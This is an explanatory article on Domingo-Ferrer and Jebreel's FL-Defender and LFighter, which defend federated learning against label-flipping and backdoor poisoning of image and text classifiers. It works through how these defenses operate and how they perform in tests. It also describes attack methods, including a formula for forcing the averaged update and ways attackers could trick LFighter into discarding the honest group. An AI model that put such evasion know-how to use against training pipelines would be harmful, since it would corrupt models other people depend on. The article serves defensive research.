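# Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Najeeb Jebreel's defenses against poisoning in federated learning

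## How label flipping shows in a model's last layer

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or organizations hold, without gathering the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. Each participant trains the shared model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting model parameters, called its update. The server cannot inspect the data, so a dishonest participant can train on false labels and corrupt the shared model.

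Josep Domingo-Ferrer is a professor of computer science at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona and holds the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy, according to ICREA's *Josep Domingo Ferrer*. His colleague there, Najeeb Jebreel, earned a doctorate in 2023 with a thesis on protecting models and data in federated and centralized learning, according to the bibliography *Najeeb Jebreel*. They built two defenses, FL-Defender and LFighter, which look for signs of false labels in the model's last layer, which has one neuron for each class.

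### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current parameters $W^t$, along with a few settings such as the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of passes to make over the local data. Each participant splits its data into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that training calls for, and takes a small step against the gradient's sign. It then sends its new parameters $W_k^{t+1}$ to the server, which combines them by federated averaging, or FedAvg:

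$$W^{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, W_k^{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. A participant with a twentieth of the data gets a twentieth of the weight.

The server knows which model it sent out, so it can estimate each participant's gradients from the model that comes back. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, the preprint that became LFighter, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) compute $(W^t - W_k^{t+1})/\eta$ for each participant. The result is roughly the sum of all the gradients in that participant's local training, and "gradient" refers to this sum when a server examines an update.

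How much honest updates differ depends on how the data are distributed among participants. The data are iid (independent and identically distributed) if every participant holds all the classes in about the same proportions, and non-iid if the proportions differ. McMahan and colleagues took non-iid data to be the normal case, because the data on one person's phone do not represent the population.

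### Kinds of attack

An attacker can interfere at two points. In data poisoning the attacker falsifies training examples and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning the attacker alters the parameters directly before sending them. Plain averaging offers no protection against a well-informed model poisoner, as Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems*, show with a one-line proof. Suppose the server adds up the participants' parameter changes $\delta_u$ with weights $\alpha_u$, and attacker $m$ wants the sum to equal some vector $T$. The attacker sends

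$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{\alpha_m}\Big(T - \sum_{u \neq m} \alpha_u \delta_u\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $T$. This requires knowing what everyone else will send, but near the end of training the changes are small and similar from round to round, so the attacker can estimate them from the previous round.

Attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted attacks, often called Byzantine attacks, try to stop the model from converging or to ruin its overall performance. Targeted attacks make the model misclassify certain inputs without changing the rest of its behavior. In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) consider targeted attacks more serious because they are stealthy.

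Label flipping is a targeted data-poisoning attack. The attacker relabels every training example of a source class as a target class and leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, the attacker might relabel fraudulent transactions as "non-fraudulent". This requires no expertise and almost no computing. A backdoor attack also adds a pattern to the inputs. The attacker might put a small sticker on pictures of stop signs and label them "speed limit", while pictures without the sticker keep their correct labels. The trained model then gives the attacker's answer only when the sticker is present.

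Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that label flipping can work with very few attackers. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit, and then added fake participants who labeled their 1s as 7s. One fake participant caused the model to classify 35.9% of the test 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The setup favored the attacker because only one honest participant had any 1s to counteract the mislabeled ones.

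### Measuring the damage

Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly, and source-class accuracy is the same share among source-class examples. The attack success rate is the share of targeted test examples that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. For label flipping these are the source-class examples, and for a backdoor they are the examples carrying the pattern. Both papers also report test error, the value of the training loss on test data. The LFighter preprint adds the coefficient of variation of source-class accuracy because someone may use the model before training ends. This is the standard deviation of that accuracy over the training rounds divided by its mean.

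An attack success rate means little without the rate for the same model when nobody attacks. That baseline was 0.0% in the digit experiment of Fung and colleagues, but dogs and cats are harder to tell apart. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer distributed CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, iid among 20 participants. With plain FedAvg and no attackers, the model labeled 15.6% of the test dogs as cats. When four of the 20 participants flipped their dog labels to cat, the figure rose to 33.6%. The attack therefore accounts for 18 percentage points, a little over half of the 33.6%.

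In the same test, source-class accuracy fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 75.3%. Dogs, the source class, make up a tenth of the test images, so even a large drop in accuracy on them barely changes the average. A server that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the drop.

### What earlier defenses assume

Tests compare both FL-Defender and LFighter with four existing defenses. The median rule sets each parameter of the shared model to the median of the participants' values, so a few extreme values have little influence. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, removes a fixed fraction from both ends and averages the rest. Multi-Krum discards the updates farthest from the others and averages the rest. FoolsGold, proposed by Fung and colleagues, reduces the influence of participants whose updates keep pointing in similar directions.

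The median and the trimmed mean rely on honest values being close together, and the trimmed mean also requires a rough estimate of the share of participants who are attackers. Multi-Krum builds on Krum, which keeps the single update with the smallest summed squared distance to its nearest neighbors. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues explain that Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers among $m$ participants holds if $2f + 2 < m$, and that the server has to supply $f$. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* lists Krum and the median among the defenses for identically distributed data. With non-iid data, an honest participant whose data are unusual can look like an outlier.

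FoolsGold assumes that attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest updates do, because attackers share a goal. This works if honest participants hold varied data, but if their data are alike, FoolsGold reduces their influence too. The median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum rely on nearly the opposite assumption, that honest participants resemble each other.

The median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum are also less effective against label flipping in large models, because they work on all the parameters and a flipped label alters only a small part of a large update. FoolsGold already concentrated on the last layer's weights, but Jebreel and colleagues objected that earlier work on it and on other defenses that examined selected parts of an update had not shown why those parts should reveal an attack. They explain why with a short calculation.

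### The error at an output neuron

Each neuron $i$ in the last layer receives the activations $a$ of the layer before it, multiplies them by its weights $w_i$ and adds its bias $b_i$, which gives an output $o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The label is a list $y$ with a 1 for the labeled class and a 0 for every other class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves $-\log p_c$ for the labeled class $c$, and substituting the softmax formula gives

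$$\mathcal{L} = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to $o_i$. The logarithm contributes $e^{o_i}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. The term $-o_c$ contributes $-1$ if $i$ is the labeled class and nothing otherwise. The error at neuron $i$ is therefore

$$\delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the neuron's weights is $\delta_i a$ and the gradient of its bias is $\delta_i$. (Both papers also include a factor for an activation function on the last layer; it equals 1 when the outputs go directly into softmax.) All the neurons receive the same $a$, so for a given example their gradients differ only in $\delta_i$.

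Take a picture of a dog for which the model gives dog 0.7, cat 0.2 and car 0.1.

| Neuron | Probability | Error if the label is "dog" | Error if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative error raises a neuron's output and a positive error lowers it. With the true label, the step raises the dog neuron's output and lowers the cat neuron's. The false label reverses both changes and makes them much larger, because the model was fairly confident of the right answer. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, flipping the label adds 1 to the error at the source neuron (dog), subtracts 1 from the error at the target neuron (cat) and leaves every other error, such as the car neuron's, unchanged. For this picture, the gradients of the dog and cat neurons, taken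 together, point in nearly opposite directions under the two labels, about 165 degrees apart.

The contrast should also last through training. Honest participants and attackers label cars the same way, so the errors on cars shrink as the model improves. Because they label dogs differently, the honest participants undo part of the attackers' work each round. Jebreel and colleagues tracked the gradients during training with 10% and 30% attackers, on iid digits and on non-iid photographs, and found that the source and target neurons' gradients stayed larger than the rest throughout.

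A backdoor attack is harder to detect in the last layer than label flipping, because the attacker also trains on clean source-class pictures with their correct labels. These push the same neurons in the direction that honest training would.

### One participant, two updates

To examine this in a real network, Jebreel and colleagues had one participant train ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on its share of iid CIFAR10 data. The participant first trained honestly, then relabeled its cat images as dogs (the reverse of the flip in their main experiments) and trained again. The table compares the two sets of gradients; "relevant" neurons are those of the source and target classes.

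| Part of the model | Magnitude, honest | Magnitude, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Relevant neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other last-layer neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

Over the whole model, the two updates are nearly identical. In the two relevant neurons, the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, and the poisoned gradient is nearly three times as large. The angle is smaller than the 165 degrees for the single dog picture, as expected, because an update sums over thousands of examples, most of them correctly labeled.

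The magnitudes help explain the tiny angle in the top row. The honest gradient of the last layer is about 4,800 times shorter than that of the whole model. Even if the last layer's gradient had reversed direction, the whole model's gradient would have turned by less than 0.03 degrees. Any distance or angle computed over all 11 million parameters therefore in effect measures the other layers.

The preprint gives three reasons why the attack is harder to see in those other layers. The error at a neuron deep inside the network combines the errors of all the neurons after it, so the contribution of the two relevant neurons mixes with that of the others. Early layers mostly extract features common to many classes, such as edges, which the model has to detect in a picture of a dog whatever its label. And many parameters in a large network are redundant, so including them makes the comparison larger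 without adding information about the labels.

This comparison uses a pair of updates from one participant, which a server never has. The server has to compare updates from different participants, and honest ones also vary. Jebreel and colleagues plotted such updates using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. For a digit classifier with about 22,000 parameters and iid data, 30 poisoned updates were separate from 70 honest ones even when the plot used the whole model. For ResNet18, with six attackers among 20 participants, the whole-model plot no longer separated them, but plots of the last layer and of the two relevant neurons did.

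Non-iid data weaken the signal because the error $p_i - y_i$ for the cat neuron is negative on cats and positive on everything else, and the neuron's gradient adds up these errors over a participant's whole data set. An honest participant with many cats will therefore send a quite different gradient for that neuron than an honest participant with none. For the same reason, these gradients can reveal which classes an honest participant holds. When Jebreel and colleagues gave the 20 participants moderately unequal class mixes, even the last layer as a whole no longer separated the updates well, but the two relevant neurons still separated them more clearly.

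In the most extreme case, each participant held only one digit. Four attackers relabeled their 7s as 1s, and their updates were very close to those of the honest participants who held 1s, because both groups were training the model to answer "1".

Even with iid data, the raw last layer may not be enough to expose label flippers. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer measured how far each of 20 ResNet18 updates pointed away from the center of the group, and the flippers' last-layer gradients stood out only after PCA removed some of the unrelated variation. The neurons not involved in the flip, eight out of ten in CIFAR10, dilute the contrast, so a defense that examines the last layer still has to isolate the relevant part of it.

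### The 2020 precursor

The group first used the last layer against a different attack, in which participants upload random updates to keep the model from converging. Existing defenses required a lot of computation on the server, which defeats part of the purpose of spreading the work over many devices. *Efficient detection of Byzantine attacks in federated learning using last layer biases* (Jebreel, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2020) reduces that computation by using the last layer's biases, which are few, one for each class. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the method detected attackers about as accurately as existing methods in far less time.

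The group later wrote that the 2020 method dealt only with model poisoning and assumed that the data were iid and that honest and malicious updates would form two separate clusters. The method also came without an explanation of why the biases should be informative, which the $p_i - y_i$ argument later provided.

Other researchers have since independently found the last layer useful. *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* describes CosDefense, which compares the last-layer weights of each update with those of the shared model and flags participants whose similarity score is far above the average. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer needed more than the last-layer biases to defend against label flipping under non-iid data, so both of their later defenses use the full last-layer gradients. FL-Defender weights participants by their agreement with the majority,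 and LFighter removes a suspicious group of updates.

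## FL-Defender: weighting participants by agreement with the majority

In FL-Defender, which Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2023, the server gives each participant a weight that depends on how well its last-layer gradients have agreed with the majority's so far. It then averages the updates with those weights, without trying to decide who is an attacker. The method requires an honest server that can read every update, and it assumes that at least 80% of the participants are honest.

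### From gradients to a score

In each round the server estimates the last-layer gradient $\nabla_i$ of every selected participant and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$cs(\nabla_i, \nabla_j) = \frac{\nabla_i \cdot \nabla_j}{\|\nabla_i\|\,\|\nabla_j\|}$$

The result is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer prefer this measure to distance because an attacker can scale an update to avoid detection but has to keep its direction for the attack to work.

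Each participant now has a list of similarities, one for each participant in the round, and the server compares these lists instead of the gradients because they separate attackers from honest participants more sharply. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between any two of 16 honest participants, 0.7 between any two of four attackers, and 0.1 between an honest participant and an attacker. If the server scaled all the gradients to length 1, an attacker's gradient would be 1.5 times as far from an honest one as two honest gradients are from each other. For the lists, the ratio is about 4.5, because an attacker's list differs from an honest one in every entry, while two honest lists differ only in the entries for those two participants. When Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer compared several kinds of features on non-iid CIFAR10, only the features built from these lists clearly separated label flippers from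 honest participants.

The server next uses PCA to compress each list to two numbers, so that each participant becomes a point in a plane. With many participants the lists are long, and compressing them makes it harder for an attacker to hide among minor variations. The server then takes the median of each coordinate to get the centroid. A minority of extreme points can hardly move a median, so the centroid should lie among the honest participants. A participant's score for the round is the cosine similarity between its point and the centroid.

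Standard PCA puts the average of all the points at the origin, which separates the scores of attackers from those of honest participants. If 16 honest points coincide at $h$ and four attackers' points coincide at $a$, then $16h + 4a = 0$, so $h = -a/4$. The two groups lie in opposite directions from the origin, so honest participants score 1 and attackers score −1. Without attackers, however, the median lies close to the average, and its direction from the origin depends on small differences among honest participants, so some of them will get low scores because of those differences alone.

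### From scores to weights

One round's score is noisy, so the server adds it to a running total $H_k$ for each participant, which starts at zero. It then finds the first quartile $Q_1$ of all the totals, the value that separates the lowest quarter from the rest, and computes

$$\gamma_k = \max(0,\ H_k - Q_1), \qquad W^{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k \gamma_k W_k^{t+1}}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

where the sums run over the participants in the round. Subtracting the quartile makes the lowest totals negative, and setting negative values to zero removes those participants from the average. The algorithm also divides the weights by the largest one, which puts them between 0 and 1 but cancels out in the average. Unlike in FedAvg, the amount of data behind an update has no effect on its weight.

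Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the shared model converges whenever FedAvg does, because the weights add up to 1. The result may differ from FedAvg's, though, if the participants with zero weight hold data that the others lack.

With 20 participants and no ties, $Q_1$ lies between the fifth- and sixth-lowest totals, so the five participants with the lowest totals get a weight of zero in every round. If four participants attack and have the four lowest totals, the server also drops one honest participant. If nobody attacks, it drops five honest ones.

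The rule also magnifies small differences among the participants who remain. Suppose nobody attacks and the totals are 71, 72 and so on up to 90. With the usual interpolation, $Q_1$ is 75.75, so the participant with 76 gets a weight of 0.25. The participant with 90 has a total only 18% higher but gets a weight of 14.25, which is 57 times as large.

With six attackers, even a perfect ranking leaves one of them with a positive weight, though it may be very small. If the attackers' totals are −70, −68, −66, −64, −62 and −60 and the honest totals are all near 80, $Q_1$ is −60.5. The sixth attacker gets a weight of 0.5 and each honest participant gets about 140. The attacker's weight would matter more if the attackers' totals were closer to the honest ones. A larger group of attackers is also dangerous because it can pull the centroid toward itself.

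Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer assume that at most 20% of participants are attackers, which is less than the quarter that the rule removes. They defend this limit as realistic with the example of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which has so many users that controlling even a small percentage of their devices would take enormous resources. This argument does not apply to a group of 20 banks or hospitals, where five dishonest members make up 25%. It also depends on every participant being a real device. An attacker who can register fake participants, as in the digit experiment of Fung and colleagues, does not have to take over anyone's phone.

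### What the running total does over time

The running total is a sum, not an average, so it depends on how often the server selects a participant. If two honest participants score 0.9 whenever they take part, then after 100 rounds the one selected 50 times has a total of 45 and the one selected ten times has 9. If $Q_1$ is 5, their weights are 40 and 4. If $Q_1$ is 9 or more, the second participant's weight is zero. A phone that is rarely online could therefore send honest updates throughout training and barely affect the model.

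Selecting participants at random with equal chances would make the totals more even over a long training run, but phones are not equally available. The tests on CIFAR10 and IMDB could not reveal this problem because all 20 participants trained in every round.

The running total can also protect an attacker who starts late. If a participant behaves honestly until its total is 20 above the quartile and then attacks, it keeps some weight until that lead is gone. This takes at least ten rounds, because each round its total can fall by at most 1 and the quartile can rise by at most 1.

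### Tests against label flipping

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer ran their tests with 20 participants, of whom zero, two or four were attackers, and averaged the results over the last ten rounds. They tested the dog-to-cat flip on CIFAR10 and label flipping on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, where the attackers relabeled positive reviews as negative. The table gives the results with four attackers, in percent.

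| Rule | CIFAR10 iid: source-class accuracy | CIFAR10 iid: attack success | CIFAR10 non-iid: source-class accuracy | CIFAR10 non-iid: attack success | IMDB: source-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.0 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Median | 54.2 | 25.3 | 48.8 | 32.3 | 56.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.9 | 37.7 | 21.5 | 51.5 | 30.4 |
| FoolsGold | 63.0 | 16.4 | 51.1 | 25.5 | 86.4 |
| FL-Defender | 65.1 | 15.0 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 86.4 |

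On iid photographs, FL-Defender undid most of the attack's damage. Its accuracy on dogs, the source class, was 67.6% without attackers and only 2.5 points lower with them. Its lead over FoolsGold is too small to be meaningful, since the six rules tested ranged from 63.6% to 67.6% on dogs even without an attack.

FL-Defender's lead over FoolsGold is larger on non-iid photographs, mainly because it did less harm to honest participants whose data differed from the others'. Without attackers, FL-Defender classified 66.2% of the dogs correctly and FoolsGold only 52.9%. Four attackers lowered FL-Defender's figure by 8.1 points and FoolsGold's by 1.8, but FL-Defender still produced the better model.

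Multi-Krum did worse than FedAvg on all three, although in theory it can withstand eight attackers among 20 participants. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer attribute this to its use of all the layers, which led it to discard honest updates and keep poisoned ones.

On IMDB, FL-Defender and FoolsGold practically tied. The attack success rate was about 13.6% for both, no higher than FedAvg's 14.1% without attackers. The rate is above zero even without attackers because, with only two classes, every positive review that the model gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker. FoolsGold had slightly better overall accuracy, 88.5% against 88.0%. The data suited FoolsGold well because honest participants' reviews varied.

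Dropping five participants reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. Without attackers, FL-Defender's overall accuracy was 76.8% on iid CIFAR10 and 75.0% on non-iid CIFAR10, compared with 76.9% and 75.9% for FedAvg. The loss would probably be larger if a dropped participant were one of the few with examples of some class. FL-Defender and FoolsGold generally required the least computing time on the server of the defenses.

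### Backdoors

For the backdoor tests, the attackers put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of car pictures and labeled them as planes. On MNIST they did the same with 9s, which they labeled as 0s. With four attackers and non-iid MNIST data, both FL-Defender and FoolsGold kept the model close to what it would have been without an attack, while the attack succeeded almost every time against the other rules. On iid CIFAR10, only FL-Defender kept the model close to its unattacked state. On non-iid CIFAR10 every method did poorly, though FL-Defender did better than the rest.

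This is partly because the attackers also train on clean pictures. The error $p_i - y_i$ also suggests that they need only small gradients to maintain the backdoor once the model has learned it. Honest participants directly undo what the attackers teach with flipped labels, but they cannot do so here because they have no pictures with the white square. Once the model confidently answers "plane" for cars with the square, the errors on those pictures are close to zero, which keeps the attackers' gradients on them small.

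In *FLAB*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the clean examples in attackers' data can hide a backdoor's effect on the last-layer biases. They had half the participants plant a backdoor in a digit classifier and plotted these biases. When 10% of the attackers' examples carried the pattern, all the biases looked normal. The target class stood out more as the proportion rose. Their defense looks for a class whose bias is unusual in many updates at once. It identified the target class in 66% of rounds when 10% of the attackers' examples carried the pattern, and in every round at 30%.

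After FL-Defender, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer wanted to study how backdoors behave in other parts of a network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) does this outside federated learning. In its setting, a user has a few clean examples and a single finished model that may contain a backdoor, and wants to screen each new input.

They passed clean and poisoned images through networks with backdoors. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the average activations of clean images from the target class. The difference between clean and poisoned images grew from layer to layer until the network reacted to the backdoor pattern, after which the poisoned images moved toward the target class. The difference was largest in the second half of the network. Earlier detectors used the layer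 just before the final classification layers, but the difference did not always peak there.

The user can choose which layers to check without having seen a poisoned image. Among the later layers, the user picks the one where clean images' similarity to their class average rises most, along with the two layers before it. An input is suspicious if its total similarity over those three layers is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images.

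Across six kinds of backdoor, this caught an average of 98.1% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR10 and practically all of them on a set of traffic signs. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean inputs on CIFAR10 and 5.9% on the traffic signs. Activation clustering, an earlier detector, caught 96.9% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR10 but also flagged 31.8% of clean inputs, and it caught only 24.7% of poisoned inputs on the traffic signs.

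A federated server could not use this method to screen updates, because the method compares a model's responses to individual inputs and the server receives no inputs. Someone with clean examples could still use the method to protect the finished model.

### Independent tests

In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a modified FL-Defender as part of their defense. They replaced the running sum with a moving average in which the latest score counts for 20%, which largely removes the advantage of frequent selection. They also first filtered out updates that pointed away from the average, and averaged all participants above the quartile without FL-Defender's weights. In their experiment, two of ten participants relabeled CIFAR10 dogs as cats while training LeNet, a much smaller network than ResNet18.

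Over rounds 21 to 50, these filters alone gave a source-class accuracy of 35.8% and an attack success rate of 33.1%, compared with 19.5% and 47.1% for FedAvg. The filters helped, but far less than in the original tests. With ten participants, the quartile rule removes three, so a perfect ranking would have excluded both attackers in every round. The full Secure-CHG system lowered attack success to 18.8%, which suggests that attackers often got past the filters. That system also uses the training loss that each participant reports, which an attacker could falsify.

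Che and colleagues argue that such filters fail late in training, when all updates shrink and poisoned ones become hard to distinguish. Shrinking alone should not affect FL-Defender, since cosine similarity ignores length. The argument also assumes that honest updates turn into random noise and that attackers deliberately keep their updates equally small. These assumptions fit a careful backdoor attacker better than ordinary label flipping, where honest participants and attackers keep disagreeing about the same pictures. The smaller network may be part of the explanation, because it was already worse at telling dogs from cats.

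In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) compared FL-Defender with their own method for detecting malicious traffic from internet-connected household devices, using 20 participants, up to half of them attackers. The benchmark site Wizwand lists FL-Defender's accuracy as 97.0% without an attack and 51.3% under label flipping, hardly better than guessing between two classes. When attackers instead enlarged their updates to outweigh the others, FL-Defender reached 95.4%, against 45.1% for FedAvg, according to Wizwand's *Federated Learning Defense on N-BaIoT Model Scaling Attack Scenario 1 (test)*.

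Wizwand does not list the share of attackers. If half the participants were attackers, the label-flipping result is unsurprising, because there was no honest majority to determine the centroid and the quartile rule could remove only five of the ten attackers. The good result against enlarged updates would then be harder to explain. Enlarging an update does not change its cosine similarity to the others, so the attackers in that test probably differed in number or training data.

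## LFighter: removing the suspicious group of updates

Unlike FL-Defender, LFighter sorts the participants into two groups in every round. The server discards one group's updates and combines the rest with ordinary FedAvg. It keeps no record of earlier rounds, so a participant whose update is discarded in one round has full weight again in the next if it is placed in the group that is kept.

### Choosing the neurons and the group

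The server estimates each participant's last-layer gradient and measures the length of each neuron's part. It sums these lengths across participants and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target, since label flipping keeps the gradients of those two neurons large. The server does not need to identify which is the source.

It then ignores the rest of each gradient. With ResNet18, this leaves about a thousand of the 11 million numbers per participant. The server splits the participants into two groups with k-means, which assigns each participant to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

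To decide which group to discard, Jebreel and colleagues use size and tightness. Attackers are probably the smaller group, and their gradients usually resemble each other more because they share a goal. For each member $i$ of a group $c$, the server finds $\theta_{\max,i}$, the largest angle between that member's gradient and any other gradient in the group. The group's score is its share of the $m$ participants in the round times the average of these angles:

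$$s_c = \frac{|c|}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \theta_{\max,i}$$

The server discards the group with the lower score. The group size $|c|$ cancels, so the rule amounts to adding up each group's largest angles and discarding the group with the smaller sum. Here are three invented cases with 20 participants:

| Illustration | Group A | Group B | Scores | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, tight group | 14 at 80° | 6 at 40° | 56 and 12 | B |
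| Groups of equal size | 10 at 80° | 10 at 40° | 40 and 20 | B |
| Scattered attackers | 12 honest at 60° | 8 attackers at 100° | 36 and 40 | A, the honest group |

In the last case, the new shared model would consist entirely of the attackers' updates. That is far worse than FedAvg, which would have given them about 40% of the weight.

Even if k-means separates attackers from honest participants perfectly, the server removes the honest group whenever the attackers are scattered enough to make up for their smaller number. Their average angle would have to be more than four times the honest group's with 20% attackers, and more than 1.5 times with 40%.

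Attackers who know the rule could try to cause this, for example by each flipping a different fraction of their labels. One attacker might be enough, because the score uses each member's largest angle. If seven attackers are within 30 degrees of each other and an eighth is 100 degrees from all of them, every attacker's largest angle is 100 degrees. This approach works only if k-means still puts the eighth attacker in the same cluster as the other seven.

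A group with only one gradient has no other gradient to form an angle with, so its score is zero and the server always removes it. If k-means isolates one unusual honest participant, the server removes that participant and keeps all the attackers for that round.

Jebreel and colleagues assume an honest server and attackers who only flip labels. Up to half of the participants who hold the source class may be attackers, a much looser limit than FL-Defender's 20%. The server does not need to know how many attackers there are.

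### Rounds without attackers

K-means always returns two groups, and the server always discards one, even if nobody attacks. If 20 honest participants split into groups of 11 and 9 with the same average angle, the server discards nine honest updates. Jebreel and colleagues did not require the groups to differ by a minimum amount before the server discards one.

The loss did little harm on CIFAR10. Without attackers, the coefficient of variation of source-class accuracy was 0.13 for both LFighter and FedAvg on iid data, and 0.14 for both on non-iid data. The coefficient measures how much accuracy varied during training, not how high it was.

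Non-iid data also biases the choice of whom to drop. The two neurons' gradients depend on how many examples of those two classes a participant holds, so k-means may well separate honest participants with many dog examples from those with few. If the server then discards the first group, it loses much of the participants' information about dogs.

### Participants who each hold one class

If each participant holds only one class, honest updates form as many groups as there are classes, so splitting the participants in two makes no sense. For this case, Jebreel and colleagues replace k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds any number of dense groups and marks isolated points as outliers. The server runs it on the gradients of each participant's own two largest neurons, with a minimum group size of two.

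The server then averages the last-layer gradients within each group and finds the neuron with the largest average gradient. This neuron should correspond to the class that the group is teaching the model to predict. If two groups share the same neuron, the server treats the smaller group as the attackers and removes it. It also removes all outliers to catch an attacker who works alone.

In the digit experiment, ten participants held 1s and ten held 7s, and four of those with 7s relabeled them as 1s. The four attackers and the ten honest participants with 1s all have their largest gradient at the neuron for 1, so the server removes the group of four. The six honest participants with 7s form a separate group, which the server keeps.

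LFighter therefore works only if the attackers are fewer than the honest holders of the target class, but they may outnumber the honest holders of the source class. Jebreel and colleagues write that the defense preserves the contributions of such an honest minority. It cannot do so if the minority is a single participant, because HDBSCAN would mark that participant as an outlier. The same would happen, with or without an attack, to any participant who is the only one to hold some class.

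The pseudocode in the preprint does not quite do what the text describes. It compares each group only with those after it in the list, and marks the later group as bad if the earlier one is larger. It doesn't sort the groups by size, so if the attackers' smaller group comes first, that group isn't marked and its updates stay. It also stores only one bad group, so each new match overwrites the last. Both errors are easy to fix and may be slips in the write-up, since Jebreel and colleagues report that the defense worked at every share of attackers they tried.

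The server has to know which of the two procedures to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest plotting the gradients and looking at the shape of the groups, inferring participants' classes from the gradients of the biases, or asking participants which classes they hold, although attackers can lie. Jebreel and colleagues designed neither procedure for the many intermediate cases in which each participant holds two or three classes.

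### The original tests

Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter on six benchmarks:

| Data | Distribution | Participants | Rounds | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | iid, non-iid, one class each | 100 | 200 | 7 to 1 |
| CIFAR10 | iid, non-iid | 20 | 100 | dog to cat |
| IMDB | iid | 20 | 50 | positive to negative |

The experiments varied the share of attackers from zero to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. Jebreel's code repository for the journal article, *LFighter*, gives a maximum of 40%, so the results at 50% may appear only in the preprint. In the MNIST setup where each participant held one class, only the ten participants who held 7s could attack. A 50% share there presumably means five of those ten, or 5% of all participants.

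On non-iid CIFAR10, LFighter was the only method that remained effective at every share of attackers. On iid CIFAR10, FoolsGold also did well, while the rules that use the whole update got worse as the number of attackers grew. FoolsGold performed about as well as LFighter on IMDB but failed on iid MNIST, where honest updates were so similar that the attack almost always succeeded.

Attack success alone is not enough to judge a defense. When each participant held only one class of MNIST, the median rule kept attack success at 0% in most cases, but it also discarded so much information from honest participants that the model performed poorly.

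The table gives the coefficient of variation of source-class accuracy with 40% attackers. Lower values indicate steadier accuracy. "Undefined" means the accuracy was zero in every round.

| Rule | MNIST iid | MNIST non-iid | MNIST one class each | CIFAR10 iid | CIFAR10 non-iid | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.43 | 3.07 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
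| Multi-Krum | 0.11 | 0.44 | undefined | 1.25 | 0.45 | undefined |
| FoolsGold | 6.39 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| LFighter | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On non-iid CIFAR10, LFighter's 0.15 is almost the same as its 0.14 without an attack.

When half the participants are attackers, the groups are equal in size, so LFighter can distinguish them only by tightness. Jebreel and colleagues write that it still excluded all the attackers on iid CIFAR10. But its coefficient on iid CIFAR10 rose from 0.14 at 40% attackers to 0.24 at 50%, and on iid MNIST from 0.11 to 0.21. LFighter may have removed the wrong group in some rounds. The accuracy results might not show this, because they average only the last ten rounds.

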